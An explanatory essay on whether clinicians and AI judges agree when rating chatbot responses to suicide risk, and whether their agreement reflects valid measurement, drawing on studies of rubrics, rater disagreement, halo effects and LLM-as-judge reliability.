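Clinicians can agree about chatbot safety under some conditions. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a rubric called VERA-MH, which belongs to the mental health company Spring Health. AI systems played users with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with chatbots. Three clinicians from a team of six rated each conversation by filling in a form with 30 specific items, which determined the ratings on five dimensions. Agreement between the clinicians, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

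The rubric covers the question that divided A and C. A chatbot that fails to remind users that it is an AI gets an intermediate rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm". *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians using an earlier version of VERA-MH gave matching ratings 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension. In the later study, clinicians' ratings matched about 75% of the time.

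The rubric may not fully explain the agreement. The six clinicians worked for the same company, trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. They also read whole conversations, which gave them more context than Jafari's psychiatrists had. When they disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Still, the result suggests that differences in clinical philosophy probably don't generally prevent agreement about safety.

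The rise in reliability may come partly from measuring something narrower. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later description of the project, explains that the rubric measures safety and not effectiveness. A robotic, repetitive reply counts as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. B might call the same reply a serious failure, because a person in danger may stop asking for help. The rubric settles such questions in advance, which makes agreement easier. A company can reasonably accept the narrower measure if it also narrows its claims. It could say that its chatbot follows a particular set of practices for responding to suicide risk, which is a weaker claim than saying that the chatbot is good for people in crisis.

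Pressure to agree can narrow a construct without anyone recording the change. Jafari and colleagues kept their training to 90 minutes partly because they feared that longer discussion would produce conformity instead of independent judgement. A company that wants its psychiatrists to confer should therefore collect their independent ratings first and keep them. It can then see which views the psychiatrists dropped during the discussion and check whether anyone gave a reason.

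### Should the disagreement stay in the data?

No rubric can make everyone accept its definition. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described *essentially contested concepts*, such as art and democracy, whose proper use people dispute endlessly, with good arguments on several sides. Safety may be partly contested in this way. Psychiatrists will all reject an answer that explains how to take an overdose, but they may never agree on whether a cold reply is worse than one that encourages dependence on a machine.

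Some AI researchers therefore want to keep every rater's judgement instead of merging them into one label, a position known as *perspectivism*. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) set out this position in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* and argue that people confuse two meanings of "bias". A rater whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may understand the item better than the others. For example, members of the community that a remark targets may recognise an insult that everybody else misses, and averaging the labels treats their knowledge as error. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works in this area, including models that predict how each rater would label an item or how labels would be distributed across a population.

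Keeping every rating also means keeping the mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that careless ratings are hard to tell from unusual opinions, and they recommend catch items. These identify careless raters, but they don't show whether a surprising rating of a hard item is a slip. Repeated ratings are more useful for that.

The main objection is that a decision still needs one standard. The company's chatbot either sends an answer or it doesn't, however much opinions differ. Fleisig and colleagues concede that even models designed to represent many perspectives usually produce a single output, which researchers then compare with the majority label. Xu and Jurgens note that fairness studies in this field mostly describe how well models perform for different groups, without saying which differences would be acceptable.

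The objection is sound, but the individual ratings are still worth keeping. Suppose three psychiatrists rate one answer 5, 5 and 1 and another 4, 4 and 3, so that both average 3.67. A company that sends every answer averaging at least 3.5 would send both, while one that withholds any answer with a 1 would send only the second. Which rule is better depends on how bad it is to send a dangerous answer and how bad it is to withhold a helpful one, which the ratings don't measure. But a company that has stored only the averages can't apply the stricter rule or see that the two answers were rated differently. Jafari and colleagues suggest referring disputed answers to a human reviewer, which is sensible for rare cases, although the reviewer will also need a standard.

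### When one rater would accept several ratings

Some apparent disagreements occur between people who have the same opinion. Two psychiatrists may both think an answer could reasonably get a 3 or a 4, but choose different numbers if each has to pick one. *Rating indeterminacy* means more than one rating of an item can be correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters for a *response set* of every option they consider reasonable, instead of a *forced choice* of one.

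If psychiatrists have to call an answer "safe" or "unsafe", then:

share who choose "safe" = share who accept only "safe" + (share who accept both × chance of choosing "safe" when both seem reasonable)

Very different opinions can produce the same result, as in these two invented panels:

| | Accept only "safe" | Accept only "unsafe" | Accept both | Choose "safe" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
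| Divided panel | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Undecided panel | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% + 80% × 0.75 = 70% |

In the divided panel, 30% of the psychiatrists think "unsafe" is a reasonable label, compared with 90% in the undecided panel. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the response sets from forced choices like these, even if raters never make careless mistakes. Adding a "maybe" option solves the problem for a yes-or-no question, as long as raters use it only when both labels seem reasonable. The company should keep "maybe" separate from "cannot rate", which is for answers that lack the information needed to rate them.

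In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set. They also compared five AI judges on real comments that people had rated for toxicity by forced choice. The researchers therefore had to assume how many of the people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If 30% would have, the judge that best matched the majority labels was right about whether to allow or block a comment only 55% of the time, compared with 84% for the best judge. If 20% or fewer would have, the judge that best matched the majority labels was also the best judge. Forced choices can lead a company to choose a much worse judge, but how often this happens depends on how many raters would have accepted another answer, which few projects measure.

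Each psychiatrist could mark the lowest and highest rating they would defend on the company's five-point scale. If one accepts 3 to 4 and another accepts 4 to 5, both would accept a 4, and forcing them to choose single ratings could exaggerate their disagreement by producing a 3 and a 5. If A accepts only 4 to 5 for boundaries and C accepts only a 2, they really do disagree. Ranges also help explain unstable ratings, since a psychiatrist who accepts both 3 and 4 may give a 3 this month and a 4 next month without having changed their mind. But the company should report how wide the ranges are, because a psychiatrist who accepts everything from 1 to 5 would count as agreeing with everyone.

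## If raters agree, are they measuring the right thing?

Suppose the company rewrites its rubric and agreement among its psychiatrists rises to 0.80. The new scores could be a good measure of safety, but agreement would also rise if the rubric led every psychiatrist to look for a helpline.

### How raters come to share a mistake

Raters may agree because they hold the same false belief. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which people and ChatGPT rated romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with people's at 0.21 to 0.35, but neither correlated at more than about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Exchanging contact details depends on more than attraction, so even perfect ratings might have predicted it poorly. But people and ChatGPT both mistook negation for a sign of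 rejection, when in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction.

Raters can also respond to form instead of content. MT-Bench is a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, with people's votes for the better one. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted 67.4% of these votes from surface features alone, compared with about half by guessing. An AI judge could therefore match many of the votes without understanding the answers. The voters may still have considered content, since better answers may also be longer or better organised.

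Sometimes raters follow their instructions exactly but measure the wrong thing because the instructions are wrong. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), the researchers wanted to count falsehoods that AI agents had asserted. The AI judge marked any statement that conflicted with the facts, so it blamed agents for teammates' mistakes that they had only reported. The same error appeared when the researchers scored the labels of three capable judges in the same way.

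Training can have a similar effect. If a trainer praises answers that ask directly about suicidal thoughts, the psychiatrists may all learn to reward that question, even when a user only wants to know about a missed dose of medication.

### Can raters who disagree still be right?

The score that people use must be reliable to be valid, but the individual ratings that go into it don't have to be. A score's correlation with an outcome can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, and averaging ratings raises that limit.

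In one hypothetical panel, each psychiatrist's ratings correlate at 0.40 with the true safety of the answers, and their errors are independent, so two psychiatrists' ratings correlate at only 0.40² = 0.16. In a second panel, everyone looks for a helpline in the answers. Their ratings correlate at 0.64 with each other, but the presence of a helpline correlates at only 0.30 with safety.

| Panel | Correlation between two psychiatrists | One psychiatrist's correlation with safety | Average of ten | Average of 30 |
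|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges safety, with large independent errors | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Looks for a helpline | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

If the company looked only at agreement, it would prefer the second panel, although the first panel's average is far more valid. The example assumes that the first panel's errors are independent, which the company can't confirm from the ratings alone.

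### What forecasters reward in each other's reasoning

Forecasting is a good place to test ratings against outcomes, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed a tournament in which people estimated the probability of world events and explained their reasoning. Other forecasters, who didn't see the probabilities, used a checklist of good forecasting practice to rate how useful the explanations were, from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations.

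Agreement between raters was low, with an average kappa of 0.24 and an average correlation of 0.33 among the 850 pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same explanations. But each explanation had about 11 ratings, and the average of those ratings had a reliability of roughly 0.85 by the Spearman-Brown formula, so it could have correlated at up to 0.92 with a perfectly reliable outcome.

The ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, measured against the median of other recent forecasts. Low agreement between raters can't explain such a weak result. Luck explains some of it, because an event with a true probability of 10% still happens one time in ten, and when it does, a good forecast looks bad. When the researchers averaged over at least ten forecasts by the same person, which removes much of the luck, the correlation rose to 0.40 across 141 forecasters. The ratings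 were therefore somewhat useful for finding good forecasters, but hardly useful for identifying which individual forecasts were good.

To find out what the raters had rewarded, Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score every explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning. They then compared how strongly each pattern, and the explanation's length, predicted the human ratings and the forecast's accuracy.

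| Feature of the explanation | Relation to human ratings | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Correlation of 0.62, and the largest weight of any feature | Correlation of −0.03, and a small negative weight |
| Use of facts | Correlation of 0.64, and a large weight | Positive correlation, but little weight alongside the other features |
| Extreme confidence | Almost no weight | The largest weight of any feature, and negative |

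The raters mostly knew which features were good and bad. Features that correlated with accuracy tended to correlate with higher ratings too, and the two sets of correlations correlated with each other at 0.45. But the raters misjudged how much each feature mattered. When the researchers put all the features into one statistical model, the weights that best predicted the ratings correlated at only 0.06 with the weights that best predicted accuracy.

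A weighted combination of GPT-4o's pattern scores correlated at 0.23 with the accuracy of single forecasts, more than three times the correlation for human ratings. The comparison favours the AI, because the researchers had chosen the weights to predict accuracy in earlier seasons, whereas people were rating usefulness. A long explanation full of facts can help another forecaster even when its author's estimate is poor. In a second study, where people rated how much explanations helped them update their own forecasts, human ratings correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and the AI's scores at 0.16. The tournament ratings are therefore a bad measure of accuracy, but they may be a reasonable measure of usefulness.

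### Two constructs, two methods

Few constructs have an outcome as clear as a forecast's. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) offers a test that doesn't need such an outcome. Researchers measure at least two constructs, which Campbell and Fiske call "traits", each by at least two methods. They then compare all the correlations in a table called the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

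Suppose the company measures the safety and warmth of its chatbot's answers. One method is the psychiatrists' ratings. The other is a checklist, on which crisis workers record specific features of each answer, such as whether it gives correct dose information or acknowledges the user's distress. These are two invented sets of results:

| Correlation between | Supports validity | Undermines validity |
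|---|---|---|
| Rated safety and checklist safety | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Rated warmth and checklist warmth | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Rated safety and rated warmth | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Checklist safety and checklist warmth | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Rated safety and checklist warmth | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Rated warmth and checklist safety | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Campbell and Fiske first require that two measures of the same construct correlate substantially. Both sets of results meet this requirement, and a company that calculated only the 0.40 correlation between rated and checklist safety might be satisfied. The second requirement is that this correlation be higher than those between different constructs measured by different methods. The results on the right fail this requirement because rated safety correlates as strongly with checklist warmth as with checklist safety.

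The third requirement is that two measures of one construct correlate more strongly than two different constructs measured by the same method. On the right, the psychiatrists' safety ratings correlate at 0.75 with their warmth ratings but at only 0.40 with the safety checklist. The checklist gives a correlation of only 0.30 between safety and warmth, so the psychiatrists are probably rating a general impression twice, even if safe answers really are warmer. With three or more constructs, researchers also check that the pattern of relations between them is similar across methods.

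Real results often fall in between. Campbell and Fiske discuss data from Mayo, in which 166 people's peers rated their intelligence and effort. The ratings correlated reasonably well with objective measures of the same traits, at 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort. But rated intelligence also correlated at 0.46 with the objective measure of effort, and the two ratings correlated at 0.66 with each other, compared with 0.10 for the two objective measures. Peers seem to have rated people as more intelligent because they worked hard.

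Most of the matrices Campbell and Fiske found in the literature were worse than this, and the method usually affected scores more than the trait did. Their search wasn't exhaustive, but they didn't pick bad examples on purpose.

They also define reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring something, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. Three psychiatrists who trained together and use one rubric measure in very similar ways, so their agreement is mostly evidence of reliability. Agreement between the psychiatrists and, say, records of what users did next would be much better evidence of validity.

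Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the original method compares raw correlations, which measurement error lowers by different amounts, and has no formal tests of whether one correlation is really higher than another. They measure each construct with several questions so that they can correct the correlations for error, then test the differences between them. They also warn against assuming that differences between methods are a nuisance. If patients and psychiatrists rate warmth differently, each group may be noticing something real.

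### Halo

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. He thought this was too high to be true and attributed it to halo, the spread of one impression to every criterion. His only evidence was common sense, and halo is hard to prove without a second method because good qualities often do go together.

A study of AI explanations has this problem. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 *counterfactual explanations*, which show what would have to change in a case for an AI model to reach a different verdict. For example, one might show which features of a mushroom would have to differ for the model to call it edible. People answered five questions about each explanation: whether the model's prediction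 was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

Answers to the five questions tended to rise and fall together. *Cronbach's alpha*, which is different from Krippendorff's, was 0.88. It measures how consistently a set of questions ranks things, and its standardised form is the Spearman-Brown formula with questions in place of raters. In a *principal component analysis*, which looks for the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variance, one component accounted for 74.1% of the variance. These figures imply that any two questions correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.7. Liedeker and colleagues concluded that the five questions capture one coherent notion of perceived quality, and averaged them into a single score.

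These results could mean that there is only one construct, or that there are five qualities that people failed to tell apart. The same person answered all five questions about an explanation, so the study used only one method to measure several constructs. One question, whether the explanation was satisfying, practically asks for an overall impression. On average, people found the explanations easier to understand than to believe, but that doesn't show that they could tell which ones were understandable yet implausible.

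If the five questions all reflected one quality of the explanations that everyone could see, raters should have agreed about which explanations had it. Agreement between individual raters was low, which makes this account less convincing. Much of what the answers had in common may instead have come from each rater's own reaction.

The researchers could test this by having one group rate only plausibility and another rate only detail. If the two groups' averages still correlated strongly after a correction for unreliability, plausible explanations would in fact tend to be detailed. A much weaker correlation would point to halo. The result affects the study's main conclusion that automatic measures of explanation quality fail to reflect what users value. One of those measures, the number of features an explanation changes, may be perfectly accurate and still correlate weakly with a score that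 mostly reflects general impressions.

A large common component can also come from something nobody meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found one dominant factor in language models' scores on many tests. The factor appeared to be a proxy for model size, although it resembled general ability.

Separating the criteria seems to reduce halo, at least in AI raters. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had language models mark Portuguese school essays on five criteria, then measured how strongly the five marks still correlated after allowing for the quality of the essay and the severity of the model. When six of the cheaper models marked each criterion in a separate request, the typical correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. It is still unclear whether people show more halo than language models. Sunkavalli's first comparison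 suggested that the models showed at least as much, but in a second, where people and models marked the same English essays on the same criteria, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

Separate scoring may have a drawback. When Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score each reasoning pattern alone, only 59.6% of the scores matched those it gave when it saw all 60 together. They suggest that seeing related patterns side by side helps the model tell them apart. The company could get some of the benefits of both methods by showing its psychiatrists the definitions of all the criteria, then having them rate every answer on one criterion before starting the next.

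### Near-perfect agreement between runs of a language model

Language models make it easy to get almost perfect agreement. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used 348 responses to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. Each respondent had written a free-text submission and answered survey questions about how concerned they were about safety and rights, and how important they thought it was for AI to be explainable. A language model, Qwen3.5, scored the submissions on the same three topics five times. The ICC between the five runs was above 0.99 for every topic.

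The scores hardly matched the respondents' own answers:

| Model's score from the text | Survey answer on safety | Survey answer on rights | Survey answer on explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Explainability | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

This is part of a multitrait-multimethod matrix, and it fails Campbell and Fiske's first requirement. It does little better on the second, because the model's score for rights correlates almost as strongly with the survey answers on explainability (0.16) as with those on rights (0.18). With 348 respondents, that difference could easily be due to chance.

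The wording explains some of the mismatch. The model was asked, "Does the text talk about safety risks?", while survey respondents were asked how concerned they were. An organisation can write a lot about a risk without worrying much about it. Business associations, for instance, stressed the risks more in their submissions than in the survey. The model may therefore have measured quite well how much organisations stress risks in public. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth either, because people may also slant their answers to it. The study shows that one measure can't replace the other, but it doesn't establish what each one measures.

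Five runs of one model are closer to one psychiatrist rating the same answers five times than to five psychiatrists. An ICC of 0.99 is therefore evidence that one rater is stable, but that rater may still be consistently biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 but were strongly influenced by an answer's position. In Sunkavalli's study, averaging repeated marks from one model made them more stable but not accurate enough to match a trained person. The best model came closer to a trained rater's marks than a second trained rater did, but only on one of four sets of English essays.

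Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Contreras relied mainly on human ratings to check language models' descriptions of themselves, partly because AI judges might share biases with the models they were judging.

A model can also give correct labels for the wrong reasons. Pita discusses an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues trained models to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The models learned to answer yes when the sentences shared most of their words. This shortcut usually gives the right answer, so an ordinary test would not have exposed it. But "The doctor paid the actor" shares every word with "The actor paid the doctor" and doesn't follow from it. On test items where the shortcut fails, the models scored below 10%, while expert annotators scored 97%.

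Psychiatrists who read the same textbooks and attended the same calibration session can also rely on the same shortcut, as separate runs of a model do, though the psychiatrists' mistakes are probably less alike. The company can ask them for their reasons, but that is only a partial check, since people in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they hadn't made.

Pita proposes breaking a construct into parts, requiring a quotation from the text as evidence for each part, and combining the results by an explicit rule. When rating safety, for example, a rater might have to quote the sentence that gives a dose and the one that encourages a delusion. This would make it easier to find which step of a rating went wrong. It wouldn't prove that the rater based the rating on the quotation, because people and models can both reach a verdict first and then find a sentence to support it.

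### Editing the answers

An experiment gives better evidence of what raters respond to. The company can change one feature of an answer and see whether the rating changes. Chen and colleagues use two kinds of edit to test AI judges:

- *Invariance* is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes.

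Neither invariance nor sensitivity is enough alone. A psychiatrist who gives every answer a 3 has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. One who picks scores from 1 to 5 at random has a sensitivity of 0.8 and an invariance of 0.2, because a new random score differs from the old one four times in five.

Chen and colleagues tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Irrelevant edits made changes such as reordering clauses. Relevant edits made a claim broader, as when "in this basin" became "in all basins", or more emphatic, for instance by removing "may". Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. With the judges set to be about equally steady, invariance to irrelevant edits averaged 0.945, but sensitivity to relevant ones averaged only 0.319. The judges therefore missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered, a weakness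 that a test of invariance alone would not have shown. All seven were better at detecting broader claims than more emphatic ones.

For the company, an irrelevant edit might make the answer longer by repeating a point in different words. A relevant edit might change a safe dose to a lethal one. Psychiatrists who only look for a helpline would ignore both edits, so their ratings would have perfect invariance and no sensitivity. The company should choose relevant edits whose effect depends on established facts. If psychiatrists decide which edits matter, a misunderstanding they share will affect the test as well as the ratings.

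The test also needs some unedited repeats, because ratings change by chance. If a psychiatrist changes 30% of their ratings when the answers are identical, changing 35% after relevant edits is little evidence that they are sensitive to those edits. Psychiatrists may also spot an edit if they see both versions close together. The company can avoid this by randomly assigning the versions to different psychiatrists and comparing the average ratings.

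Researchers can also keep the item the same and change what raters believe about it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. The company should therefore not tell its psychiatrists which answers came from its newest chatbot.

### Known groups and outside criteria

A *known-groups comparison* tests whether ratings differ between items that should differ. The company could mix answers by experienced crisis workers with chatbot answers that an independent review had found harmful. If the psychiatrists don't rate the crisis workers' answers higher, the scores aren't measuring safety.

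Passing is weaker evidence, because the groups may differ in other ways. If every crisis worker mentions a helpline and few of the harmful answers do, psychiatrists who look only for helplines will pass easily. The company should choose groups with similar lengths, styles and numbers of helplines, then check that it hasn't introduced a new clue. The designers of RewardBench, a test for AI judges, made sure the correct answer was never the longer one, so that judges couldn't succeed by preferring long answers. According to Chen and colleagues, the shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge could beat chance by preferring short answers.

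An *outside criterion* is a result that the raters didn't produce, such as whether a user contacted a doctor after reading an answer. It should be independent of the ratings.

The criterion also has to reflect the same construct as the ratings. In *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), GPT-4.1 used about 10,000 baseball fans' comments on a game to predict how each fan had rated the experience from 0 to 10. Its predictions were within one point of the fan's rating 67% of the time. Of its large errors, 86% were too low, mostly because fans complained about queues or parking but had enjoyed the day. Hong and colleagues think this is mainly because people write about memorable incidents but rate their overall feeling, although they also found that the model gave too much weight to complaints. Psychiatrists' safety ratings might differ from users' satisfaction in a similar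 way, since the safe answer may be to refuse what the user wants.

Even a good criterion can be too noisy to use for single answers. Whether one user contacts a doctor depends on money, family and many other things the chatbot can't affect. As with the forecasters, the company will learn more by averaging over many cases. It could randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot and check whether more people seek help after using the versions its psychiatrists rate as safer. It would need many versions to estimate that relationship well. A good result would support using the ratings to choose between versions, but not to decide whether a particular answer is safe to send.
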